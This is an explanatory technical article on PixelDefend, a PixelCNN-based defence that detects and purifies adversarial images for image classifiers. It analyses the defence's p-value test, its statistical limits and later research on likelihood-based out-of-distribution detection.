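# PixelDefend: detecting and purifying adversarial images with a PixelCNN density model

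## What PixelDefend set out to do, and the concepts it uses

PixelDefend is a defence for image classifiers, neural networks that assign pictures labels such as "cat" or "truck". It addresses adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has changed slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. In *PixelDefend*, a paper for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Song, Kim and colleagues argued that such images are improbable. An attack pushes a picture out of the population the classifier learned from, so the classifier has to label something unlike its training data. In a workshop version of the paper, Song and colleagues compare this to training a network on MNIST, a set of tidy handwritten digits, and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

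If adversarial images are less probable than clean ones, a model of image probability could help detect them, and small changes that make an image more probable could reverse the attack's effect. PixelDefend does both with a PixelCNN, a neural network that gives an exact probability for a whole image. It flags inputs using a p-value, which is the rank of the input's probability among those of the training images. It purifies inputs by slightly altering their colour values, then passes the result to an unmodified classifier. The PixelCNN learns from clean images only, and purification uses no knowledge of the attack or the classifier. An operator could therefore put PixelDefend in front of a model already in service, or combine it with other defences.

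Even if every known attack produced improbable images, that would not prove that all adversarial images are improbable, because those attacks were not designed to find images that the PixelCNN rates as probable. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for an adversarial image that stays probable, or for one that still fools the classifier after purification. Song and colleagues thought such images would generally be hard to find.

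In 2017 the PixelDefend group reported, in a short workshop paper and a longer preprint, that the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 32% to 70% against the strongest attack the group tried. In February 2018 two other groups published attacks that took the purifier into account: Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Both reduced PixelDefend's accuracy, without adversarial training, to below 10%. The two groups used different attack methods, and Uesato's group was finalising its manuscript when the other paper appeared. The final version of the PixelDefend preprint dates from May 2018, after both papers.

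CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 3,072 values per image. The ICLR paper adds Fashion MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing with 784 values each. The classifiers are a 62-layer ResNet and a 16-layer VGG, two common image network designs.

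### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

Athalye and colleagues define an adversarial example of an image x as an image x′ that is a small distance from x and that the classifier gives a label other than the true one. Song and colleagues measure this distance with the L∞ norm. They write the attacked image as X + Δ and require ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε_attack, where ‖Δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. An ε_attack of 8 therefore lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values by up to 8 levels each. Many papers use a colour scale from 0 to 1, on which 8 of 255 levels is about 0.031.

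A budget of 8 allows up to 17 possible settings for each value, and therefore up to 17³⁰⁷² images around a single photograph, a number with about 3,780 digits. That is too many to check one by one, so an attack searches the set and can miss adversarial images in it.

PixelDefend's defence budget, ε_defend, is the largest change it may make to any colour value when it purifies a picture. The budget must be large enough for purification to bring the picture back to a probable region, but too large a budget may change what the picture shows. Song and colleagues choose a value that overestimates the attacker's budget while keeping accuracy on clean images high. They set it to 16 on CIFAR-10, against attack budgets of 2, 8 and 16, and to 32 on Fashion MNIST, against attack budgets of 8 and 25.

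How much the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. Athalye and colleagues use "white-box access" to mean that the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and the defence, but not the outcomes of any random choices made at test time. An attacker who knows all this about the classifier can still attack it alone, computing adversarial images as though PixelDefend did not exist, and the defender then purifies those images. An end-to-end attack treats the purifier and classifier as one system.

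Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The quantity one would like to know is stricter, since it counts an image as safe only if no allowed change whatever leads to an error. Uesato and colleagues express this worst case as the adversarial risk,

L(θ) = E[ sup ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) ],

where m_θ is the model with weights θ, ℓ is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), y is the true label, the supremum runs over all x′ within the budget around x, and E is the average over images. Computing the supremum exactly is out of reach, so researchers put a particular attack in its place. An attack that succeeds proves that an adversarial example exists. One that fails proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. A measured robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on the true one, and the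 bound can be very loose.

Adversarial training builds the same worst case into the making of the classifier. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training solves

min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ(x + δ; y; F_θ) ],

where δ ranges over the changes that the budget allows and F_θ is the network. In practice an attack supplies an approximate inner maximum: at each step the trainer attacks the current network and teaches it the correct labels for the resulting images. Song and colleagues train such networks both for comparison and as partners for PixelDefend. They vary the attack budget at random during training so that the network does not specialise in one size of change. They also compute the training attacks from the network's predicted labels, because an attack computed from the true label can leave a trace of that label in the image.

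### The attacks in the original tests

The PixelDefend experiments use five kinds of perturbation, and all but the random one rely on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each colour value, which direction of small change would raise the loss and how fast.

The random noise attack changes each colour value by an integer drawn uniformly from the range the budget allows. It is the weakest attack and serves as a baseline.

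The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once and takes one step, moving every colour value by the full budget ε_attack in the direction that raises the loss: X_adv = X + ε_attack · sign(∇L(X, y)).

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several small gradient steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to stay within the budget. Song and colleagues treat it as the same method as projected gradient descent (PGD), the name common in later work. They use steps of one colour level and set the number of steps to min(ε_attack + 4, 1.25 ε_attack), rounded down, which gives 10 steps at a budget of ε_attack = 8. Athalye and colleagues ran their own attacks until each search converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

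DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's label. It repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves the image towards that surface.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) also seeks a small change, by directly optimising an objective designed to find one. Uesato and colleagues use a loss of this type, which is the classifier's raw score for the true label minus its highest raw score for any other label. The loss turns negative once the classifier errs. Neither DeepFool nor CW enforces an L∞ budget in these tests, so Song and colleagues clip the changes they produce to ε_attack afterwards. This can make a successful attack fail, because the clipped change may no longer take the image across the decision boundary.

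### How a PixelCNN assigns a probability to an image

No table could list a probability for each of the 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, get round this with the chain rule of probability:

p(X) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one value given all the values before it. The factorisation is exact for any ordering, so the network only has to learn the factors. PixelCNN takes the pixels in raster order, row by row from the top and left to right within each row. Within each pixel, it predicts red first, then green given red, then blue given both.

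The network is a stack of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the picture and combines each position with its neighbours. An ordinary filter would also include the pixels below and to the right, which come later in the order, so the network would have access to values it is supposed to predict. PixelCNN masks the filters by setting the weights for those later pixels to zero. The first layer's mask also blocks the value being predicted. Later layers can use their own position because at that point it contains information only from earlier values. For every colour value, the network outputs a 256-way softmax, which is a set of 256 positive numbers that sum to one, each giving the probability of one colour level.

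When the image already exists, the network can evaluate all the factors in parallel. Generating a new image is much slower because the network must fix each pixel before it can predict the next. PixelDefend's detection test only scores an image, so it can use parallel evaluation, but its purification step works through the values in order, much as generation does.

Van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) describe a blind spot in the first PixelCNN in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*. With 3×3 masked filters, the model ignores up to a quarter of the region that should inform a prediction. They removed the blind spot by running two stacks of convolutions side by side, one for the rows above and one for the pixels already generated in the current row.

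PixelDefend builds on a later refinement. Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, kept the two-stack design and changed, among other things, the output. A softmax treats the 256 levels as unrelated categories, so the network has to learn from data that 127 lies next to 128. PixelCNN++ instead assumes a hidden continuous colour intensity, which rounding turns into an integer. The intensity follows a mixture of logistic distributions, which are smooth bell-shaped curves with centres μₖ, widths sₖ and weights πₖ. The probability of level x is the mass between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5:

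P(x) = Σ πₖ [σ((x + 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μₖ)/sₖ)],

with σ the logistic function and the outermost intervals extended to infinity at 0 and 255. About five curves suffice. PixelCNN++ also simplifies the treatment of colour: the deep network looks only at whole earlier pixels, and a simple linear dependence links red, green and blue within the current one.

Song and colleagues used the PixelCNN++ implementation but restored the softmax. When Salimans and colleagues made the same change to their own model, it trained more slowly and needed 1,536 output numbers per pixel. However, a softmax can represent any distribution over the intensity levels, and it directly gives the probabilities that the purification step has to compare.

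### Bits per dimension

The probability of any single image is absurdly small, so the field reports it on a logarithmic scale. For an image of I × J pixels with K colour channels,

BPD(X) = −log p(X) / (I × J × K × log 2).

Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's probability, divided by the number of colour values in the image. A lower value means the model considers the image more probable. Van den Oord and colleagues note that this is roughly the number of bits per colour value that a compression program built on the model would need. A model that considers all 256 levels equally likely scores 8.00 on CIFAR-10. Their first PixelCNN scored 3.14, and PixelCNN++ reached 2.92. For the softmax model in PixelDefend, clean CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0.

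At 3.0 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 × 3.0 = 9,216 bits, so its probability is 2⁻⁹²¹⁶. At 4.5, a cut-off that Song and colleagues use in one calculation, an image takes 13,824 bits. Those extra 4,608 bits make the second image less probable by a factor of 2⁴⁶⁰⁸, or roughly 1 followed by 1,387 zeros, although each colour value is only about 2.8 times less probable on average. A change too faint to see can therefore have a large effect on the score, because it alters thousands of values and the small losses multiply.

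The workshop paper describes the drop in likelihood of adversarial images as "several orders of magnitude". By the same arithmetic, a difference of just 0.01 bits per dimension is nine orders of magnitude on an image of this size, so such phrases can make a small difference sound large. The drop is meaningful only if it is large compared with the ordinary spread in likelihood among clean images.

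A PixelCNN's score depends mostly on how well each value fits its near neighbours. Salimans and colleagues restricted their network's input to a block 15 pixels wide and 8 high above the current pixel, plus a short strip to its left. With some added capacity, the model still reached 3.03 bits per dimension, although the pictures it generated lacked global structure. A PixelCNN should therefore be sensitive to the fine-grained patterns that attacks add, but a good score is weak evidence that the picture as a whole makes sense.

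## Measured likelihoods and the p-value test

PixelDefend depends on adversarial images being improbable, and Song and colleagues tested this. They trained a PixelCNN on the clean CIFAR-10 training images and, separately, a ResNet classifier that labels 92% of clean test images correctly. They then perturbed test images with random noise, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, all at a budget of 8, and computed every image's likelihood, which is the probability the PixelCNN gives it.

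All five perturbations clearly shifted the distribution of likelihoods downwards, although the altered images look almost the same as the originals. Song and colleagues' conference poster describes the density of an adversarial example as "usually significantly lower" than that of a clean one. The PixelCNN was trained only on clean images, so it could not have learned the signature of any particular attack, which a detector trained on adversarial images might learn.

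### The covariate-shift hypothesis

An adversarial image computed against one network often fools other networks too. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial images share a property that does not depend on the classifier, and they propose that this property is low probability. They hypothesize that adversarial images fool classifiers mainly through covariate shift, in which test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Classifiers trained on the same data all lack examples from the region into which an attack moves an image, so they tend to fail together.

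The hypothesis is that adversarial images lie in low-probability regions and that this covariate shift causes the classifier's errors. The likelihood measurements support the first claim for five perturbations, one budget and one attacked ResNet. They do not test the second, and the random noise result is evidence against it. Noise also lowers the likelihood, but the ResNet still labels 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 15% under FGSM, 6% under DeepFool and 0% under BIM and Carlini-Wagner. Low probability alone therefore does not produce the errors. The direction of the change must also matter, and in an attack that direction is computed from the classifier's gradients. Errors also occur without covariate shift, since the ResNet mislabels 8% of clean test images.

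### Deriving the p-value

Some earlier detectors used the classifier's uncertainty about its answer instead of likelihoods. Song and colleagues object that this uncertainty may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and that an attacker might exploit the error. They make the pessimistic assumption that a classifier is unreliable on any input from outside the training distribution. The detector can then ignore the classifier and test only whether the input came from that distribution. A likelihood is hard to use for this test without knowing how low is unusual.

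This is a standard problem of hypothesis testing. Let X₁, …, X_N be the training images, drawn independently from a distribution p, and let X′ be the new input, drawn from a distribution q. The null hypothesis H₀ is that p = q. The alternative H₁ is that p ≠ q. The test statistic is the number of training images that the PixelCNN rates as no more probable than the input:

T = Σ I[p_CNN(Xᵢ) ≤ p_CNN(X′)],

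where I[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. T is thus a rank. It is 0 if the input is less probable than every training image, and N if no training image is more probable than the input.

A permutation argument gives the distribution of T under H₀ without any assumption about the shape of the image distribution. Under H₀, X′ and the N training images are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping X′ with any training image leaves their joint distribution unchanged. X′ is therefore equally likely to occupy each of the N + 1 places in the ranking.

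Formally, let Tᵢ be the value of the statistic after swapping X′ with Xᵢ. Under H₀ every Tᵢ has the same distribution as T. The p-value is the share of these N + 1 arrangements, counting the original one, in which the statistic is as low as the observed value or lower. Tᵢ ≤ T holds exactly when p_CNN(Xᵢ) ≤ p_CNN(X′), which is the case for T of the training images. Adding the original arrangement gives

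p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

With four training images, for example, a clean input has a one in five chance of being the least probable of the five images. If it is, then T = 0 and p = 1/5, which is the smallest p-value the test can give with four training images, however low the input's likelihood.

For CIFAR-10, N = 50,000. Suppose 499 training images are no more probable than the input. Then T = 499 and p = 500/50,001, or about 0.01. Under H₀, about 1% of inputs would rank this low or lower. The smallest possible p-value is 1/50,001, about 0.00002, and the test gives this value to every input that scores below the whole training set, whether by a little or by thousands of bits. For the same reason, an operator cannot set a nonzero false-alarm rate below 1 in 50,001.

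The test works on a single input. Song and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Grosse and colleagues (2017), who also found that adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution, but whose statistical test needs many suspicious inputs at once. A service that must accept or reject each image as it arrives could not wait to collect that many.

In the workshop version, Song and colleagues used the raw PixelCNN probability as the detection score instead of a p-value. Switching to the p-value adds no detecting power, because a more probable image never gets a lower p-value. Both scores therefore rank images in the same order, apart from ties between inputs whose probabilities fall between those of the same two training images. The p-value does make the threshold easier to interpret, since flagging everything with p ≤ 0.01 can be expected to flag about 1% of clean inputs if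 the test's assumptions hold.

### How well it separates clean from perturbed images

If H₀ holds, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Song and colleagues plot this histogram for clean test images and for each of the five perturbations. It is almost flat for clean images. For random noise, FGSM and BIM, the p-values are concentrated at low values, and the detector works especially well on these images. The histograms for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images are also clearly not flat, but these images are less well separated from clean ones.

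The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves show the same pattern. They plot the share of perturbed images that the detector flags against the share of clean images it flags by mistake, at every possible cut-off. A good detector's curve rises steeply at the left, while a useless detector's is a diagonal line. Song and colleagues use the training images as the clean class. Since a share α of training images has a p-value of about α or less, the height of the curve at a false-alarm rate of α is the share of perturbed images with p ≤ α. The ROC curve is therefore the histogram added up from the left, and it provides no independent evidence. Both measure false alarms on images that the PixelCNN saw in training, which matters for the statistics discussed below.

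Some attacks are easier to detect than others because they change the image more. FGSM and BIM can use the full budget of 8 levels, and random noise changes a pixel value by 4.2 levels on average. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for small changes, which are harder for a density model to detect.

This is a problem for a security tool because the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. The detector is good at identifying images with random noise, but the ResNet still classifies most of those correctly. The detector is worse at identifying Carlini-Wagner images, all of which the ResNet misclassifies at this budget. Judging the detector by its average over the five perturbations would overrate it, since an attacker can choose the one that is hardest to detect.

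At a budget of 8, random noise shifts each colour value independently by one of 17 equally likely amounts. Recording each shift takes log₂ 17, or about 4.09, bits. Ignoring values so close to 0 or 255 that the noise would push them off the scale, no model can average fewer than 4.09 bits per dimension on noisy images, however well it captures photographs. Clean test images average 3.0, so noisy images must receive lower likelihoods than clean ones, whatever their effect on a classifier.

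At a budget of 2, the same calculation gives five possible shifts, which take only 2.32 bits per value to record. That is below the clean average, so the bound no longer guarantees a gap between clean and noisy images. A PixelCNN may still separate them, but the result at a budget of 8 does not establish that. No such bound applies to the gradient attacks at any budget, because FGSM, for example, computes its pattern from the image and the classifier instead of drawing it at random. Only measurement could show that images from these attacks have low likelihood.

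### A cut-off at 4.5 bits per dimension

In an appendix on random noise, Song and colleagues report that 175 of the 10,000 clean test images score above 4.5 bits per dimension. Adding random noise at a budget of 8 raises that number to 9,874. A detector with its cut-off at 4.5 would therefore catch 98.7% of the noisy images and raise a false alarm on 1.75% of the clean ones. The noise moved at least 9,699 of the images above the cut-off.

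If the training images have the same spread of scores as the test images, about 875 of the 50,000 score above the cut-off of 4.5 bits per dimension. An input exactly at the cut-off then has T ≈ 875 and a p-value of about 0.0175.

These rates look excellent, but how useful an alarm is also depends on how many inputs are perturbed in the first place. Suppose that one input in a thousand is. Among a million inputs, 1,000 are then perturbed and the detector flags about 987 of them. The other 999,000 are clean, and it flags about 17,480 of those. Of some 18,470 alarms, only 987 are real:

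987 / 18,470 ≈ 5%.

If one input in a thousand were perturbed, about 19 alarms in 20 would be false. The share of real alarms would rise to about 36% if one input in a hundred were perturbed, and to about 86% if one in ten were. The detector is therefore much more useful to a service that is attacked often than to one that is rarely attacked. To make half the alarms real at one perturbed input in a thousand, the operator would need a stricter cut-off that flags about 10 clean images in 10,000 instead of 175 while still catching nearly all the perturbed ones.

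A p-value of 0.01 means that one clean image in a hundred would rank as low or lower. This calculation also shows that the image does not necessarily have a 99% chance of being adversarial, because that chance depends on how common attacks are, which the PixelCNN cannot measure.

Random noise also stands out more than Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images do. A cut-off at 4.5 would presumably catch a smaller share of those images while raising just as many false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real.

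### Why flag harmless noise?

The ResNet labels 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, so most of the noisy images that the test flags are ones the classifier could have handled. Song and colleagues respond that the data do not guarantee this tolerance of noise. They attribute it to inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that determine how a network behaves on inputs its training data don't cover. Many networks share this bias, but a classifier could lack it and still do well on clean images.

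They prove the point by constructing such a classifier. It first computes the bits per dimension of the input. Below 4.5 it returns the ResNet's answer, and at 4.5 or above it returns one of the ten labels at random, which is right 10% of the time. On clean test images its accuracy is roughly

92% × 0.9825 + 10% × 0.0175 ≈ 90.6%.

On randomly perturbed images it is

87.3% × 0.0126 + 10% × 0.9874 ≈ 11.0%.

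Both figures assume that the ResNet is as accurate on the images below the cut-off as it is overall. The constructed classifier's accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the original's on clean images but 76 points lower on noisy ones. High accuracy on clean images therefore does not establish how a classifier behaves in regions where clean images are rare.

This argument is sound as a proof of possibility, and it supports flagging noisy inputs when the operator knows nothing about the classifier behind the detector. It is less persuasive when the operator knows the classifier. The constructed classifier fails on noise because its makers designed it to, using the PixelCNN to trigger the failure. An operator running an ordinary ResNet can measure its accuracy on noisy images and may well prefer getting 87.3% of them right to having them rejected. Whether an alarm on a noisy image is false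 therefore depends on its purpose. It is correct as a warning that the input is unusual, but if it is meant to warn that the label is wrong, it is mistaken about seven times in eight.

The same construction also works for images of extremely high probability. A classifier could give random labels to every image more probable than all the training images and still lose almost no accuracy on clean test images, because hardly any of them are that probable. If a lack of training examples is enough to make an input suspicious, then these highly probable inputs are suspicious too, but the p-value test does not flag them.

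### Exchangeability and the reference images

Song and colleagues describe their p-value as exact. The permutation argument gives an exact result, but only if the N + 1 images are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. However, the test compares the images using scores from a PixelCNN trained on X₁, …, X_N and not on X′. Training raises the likelihood of the images against which the test ranks the input. Swapping X′ with a training image therefore changes the joint distribution of the scores unless the PixelCNN is retrained on the new set.

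Any overfitting raises the likelihoods of training images relative to those of new clean images. A new clean image therefore ranks too low and gets too small a p-value, so the detector's false alarm rate exceeds its nominal rate. If the model had memorised its training set, every new photograph would score below all 50,000 reference images and get the smallest possible p-value, so the detector would flag them all.

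The nearly flat histogram of p-values for clean test images is evidence of how far the actual PixelCNN is from this extreme. Song and colleagues present it as a sign that the model generalises well. It also addresses most of the objection from exchangeability, because substantial overfitting would push the test images' p-values towards zero.

The check is weakest at the smallest p-values, where a cautious operator would most want it. With a cut-off of p ≤ 0.01, the expected number of false alarms among 10,000 test images is about 100, give or take 10, so a serious excess would be visible. At the smallest possible p-value, the expected number is 0.2, and 10,000 images are too few to tell whether the true rate matches the nominal one or is several times higher. A histogram can also look flat overall even if its extreme left edge is wrong.

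Ranking inputs against images that the PixelCNN never saw in training would fix this problem. The scores of the reference images and of a clean input would then be exchangeable, so the p-value would be valid however badly the model overfits. However, the reference set would be smaller. With the 10,000 test images as the reference set, the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.0001, five times the current minimum.

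Whatever reference images are used, the alternative hypothesis H₁ is only that p and q differ. An attack can make incoming pictures differ from CIFAR-10, but so can harmless changes such as a new camera or a different compression setting. A low p-value cannot distinguish these changes from an attack.

### A test in one direction

The test rejects an input only when its rank is low. An image more probable than every training image has T = N and a p-value of 1, the least suspicious value possible. H₁ includes every difference between the distributions p and q, but the test can detect only those that lower scores. It would miss images from a source quite unlike CIFAR-10 if they scored at least as high as clean photographs, as photographs of house numbers did in later experiments.

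Song and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry in their conclusion, writing that changes that lower an image's probability are relatively easy to detect with a PixelCNN, but changes that raise it are not. For example, after their purification step raises the likelihood of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images, the p-values barely distinguish them from normal images. A two-sided test could also flag unusually high ranks, but it would raise more false alarms on clean images and would still miss an adversarial image whose score lies in the middle of the clean range.

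The detection experiments include no attempt to produce such an image. According to the instructions Song and colleagues published with their code, the steps are to train the PixelCNN, train the classifier, attack the classifier, and then evaluate the bits per dimension of the results. The attack is finished before the PixelCNN scores anything, so the likelihood does not affect the choice of perturbation. The results therefore do not cover an attacker who takes the detector into account. The ICLR paper cites Carlini and Wagner (2017), who bypassed several earlier detectors, including the one by Grosse and colleagues.

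## Later tests of likelihood as a warning sign

The p-value test treats a low likelihood as a sign that an input is suspicious. Song and colleagues measured likelihoods only for CIFAR-10 photographs and altered copies of them, so their experiments didn't show how a PixelCNN scores pictures of other subjects. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that such pictures can receive higher likelihoods than the photographs the model was trained on.

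### House numbers scored by a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on one image collection and computed the likelihood of test images from another collection of the same format. They tested models trained on CIFAR-10 with images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Most of the experiments used Glow, a flow model, which is an invertible network that turns an image into a set of random-looking numbers with a known distribution. This lets the model compute the image's probability density exactly.

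A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images, 3.464 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on images of house numbers. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely than the CIFAR-10 test images, by 1.075 bits per dimension or about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow trained on house numbers scored 2.057 on them, only about a third of a bit per dimension better than the model trained on CIFAR-10. The whole histogram of likelihoods shifted, so a few outliers cannot explain the gap. The effect also appeared with a model trained on the clothing images of Fashion MNIST, which scored 2.958 on its own test images and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. However, a Glow trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

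Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a gated PixelCNN with a softmax output, the type of output that PixelDefend uses, and again the histogram for house numbers lay to the right of the one for CIFAR-10. Two other groups measured the effect in PixelCNN++ using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With likelihood as the score and house numbers as the foreign images, Ren, Liu and colleagues measured 0.095 in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), and Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues measured 0.083 in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), values that are both far worse than chance.

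Serrà and colleagues compared the foreign images with the CIFAR-10 training images, which are also the reference images of the p-value test, so their areas convert directly to average p-values. An area of 0.083 means that a house number is, on average, at least as probable as about 92% of the training images, giving an average p-value of about 0.92. Clean CIFAR-10 test images had an area of 0.506, or an average p-value of about 0.49. House numbers would therefore appear less suspicious than new CIFAR-10 images in a p-value test built on this PixelCNN++.

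No cut-off helps, because the house numbers rank near the top in likelihood. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, a cut-off that caught 80% of the house numbers also flagged nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

### Why simple images score well

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. They approximated the log-likelihood by a second-order expansion around the average image x₀. If the foreign distribution q and the training distribution p* have the same mean, the difference between their expected log-likelihoods is roughly

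½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*) },

where Σ is the covariance of each image set, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ∇² log p measures how the log-density curves. For a simplified Glow, this curvature is negative in every colour channel, so data that vary less around the mean lose less likelihood. House numbers do vary less. Their summed variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. All three differences have the same sign, so the expansion predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever weights the network has learned.

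The expansion is crude, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge, and the calculation covers only that simplified flow. It implies that pulling all colour values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, and they found that it did for both CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Averaging five separately trained Glow models left the problem almost unchanged, and stopping the training early would not have prevented it.

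Serrà and colleagues offer a more general account, in which likelihood mostly reflects how complex an image is. They took images of random noise, averaged them over larger and larger blocks, and scored each version. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, until each image was a single colour. They also compressed images from a dozen datasets with lossless compressors such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9. They conclude that file size could nearly replace likelihood, and would detect images from other datasets with about the same accuracy.

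This suggests that PixelDefend's PixelCNN may have responded to the fine, hard-to-compress detail that attacks such as FGSM add, and not to anything specifically adversarial. This is a conjecture, because Serrà and colleagues did not score adversarial images, but it fits two of the earlier findings. Harmless random noise stood out strongly, and the smaller changes made by DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner stood out less.

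### The most probable image can be unlike any sample

Even a perfect model can assign high likelihood to strange inputs. For example, take a Gaussian distribution over images with 3,072 colour values, centred on a uniform mid-grey picture, in which each value varies independently with standard deviation σ. The density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), so the plain grey picture has the highest density.

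A sample from this distribution would never be that grey picture. If r is a sample's distance from the centre, r²/σ² is a sum of 3,072 squared standard normal variables, with mean 3,072 and standard deviation √6,144, or about 78. Samples therefore lie about σ√3,072 ≈ 55σ from the centre, and hardly any differ from that distance by more than 3σ. If σ is 20 colour levels, a sample is grainy static whose values typically differ from grey by about 20 levels. The density at the grey picture is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at such a sample, a factor of about 1 followed by 667 zeros. Samples still lie far from the grey picture because the volume at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, which outweighs the fall in density up to about 55σ.

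Images whose log-probability is close to the average form the distribution's typical set, and almost every sample belongs to it. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete values rather than using densities, but typicality works the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 3,072 tosses is all heads, yet the chance of getting it is practically zero.

The one-sided rank test would accept the grey picture, but a two-sided test would reject it. An image's negative log-density exceeds the average by ½(r²/σ² − 3,072). Across samples, this difference has a standard deviation of about 39. For the grey picture it is −1,536, about 39 standard deviations below the average.

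### Testing both sides

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test for trained models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They conjecture that images of house numbers are like the grey picture, since a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives them high likelihoods but never generates anything similar. Their test averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of M images and measures how far this average is from the training set's average, in either direction. To set the cut-off, they repeatedly draw batches of M clean images that the model did not train on and take the distance that 99% of those batches stay within. Using images from outside the training set guards against overfitting, a weakness of the PixelDefend test.

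With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches when each batch held two images and all of them when each held ten. It also wrongly flagged 1% of clean batches. Like the test by Grosse and colleagues, it needs batches, which limits its use in front of a classifier. Serrà and colleagues object that all inputs in a batch must also be of the same type. An attacker could exploit this by sending one hostile image among many ordinary ones.

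The test also fails when foreign images score neither too high nor too low. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a PixelCNN trained on the clothing images of Fashion MNIST gave them likelihoods that overlapped almost perfectly with those of NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces. Even at M = 25, the test flagged only 1% of the letter batches, but wrongly flagged 5% of the clothing batches. They call this a fundamental limitation of using the distribution of likelihoods. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises a more basic difficulty. Typicality is a property of sequences of independent, identically distributed values, and turning images into such a sequence may be too hard with finite data and an imperfect model.

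### Dividing out the background and the complexity

Ren and colleagues kept a one-sided score but changed what it measures. They suppose that an image consists of a background and a meaningful part, and that the background dominates the likelihood. In Fashion MNIST and MNIST, the share of black pixels has a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. They therefore train a second model on corrupted images, in which a random fraction of the values has been replaced with other values. The corruption destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics, so the second model should learn only the background. The score is

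LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x),

where p_θ is the ordinary model and p_θ₀ the background model. If both predict the background equally well, it cancels out. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the area under the curve for house numbers from 0.095 to 0.931.

The method assumes this cancellation, and Serrà and colleagues object that it requires both models to capture the background equally well. The method also needs a corruption rate. Ren and colleagues chose theirs using other foreign images (greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 in the house-number experiment), although they report that simulated foreign data can be used instead. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022), a study of PixelCNN++, reports slightly lower areas with its own implementation, possibly because its network was simpler.

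Serrà and colleagues avoid the second network. They subtract the size L(x) of the losslessly compressed image, in bits per dimension, from the model's own score:

S(x) = BPD(x) − L(x).

A general-purpose compressor also encodes simple images in few bits, so simplicity no longer gives a foreign image an advantage. A high S means that the compressor encodes the image well compared with the model, which suggests that the image is foreign. The score needs no tuning. The table shows the areas under the curve that Serrà and colleagues measured for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10.

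| Images compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs from 100 classes) | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

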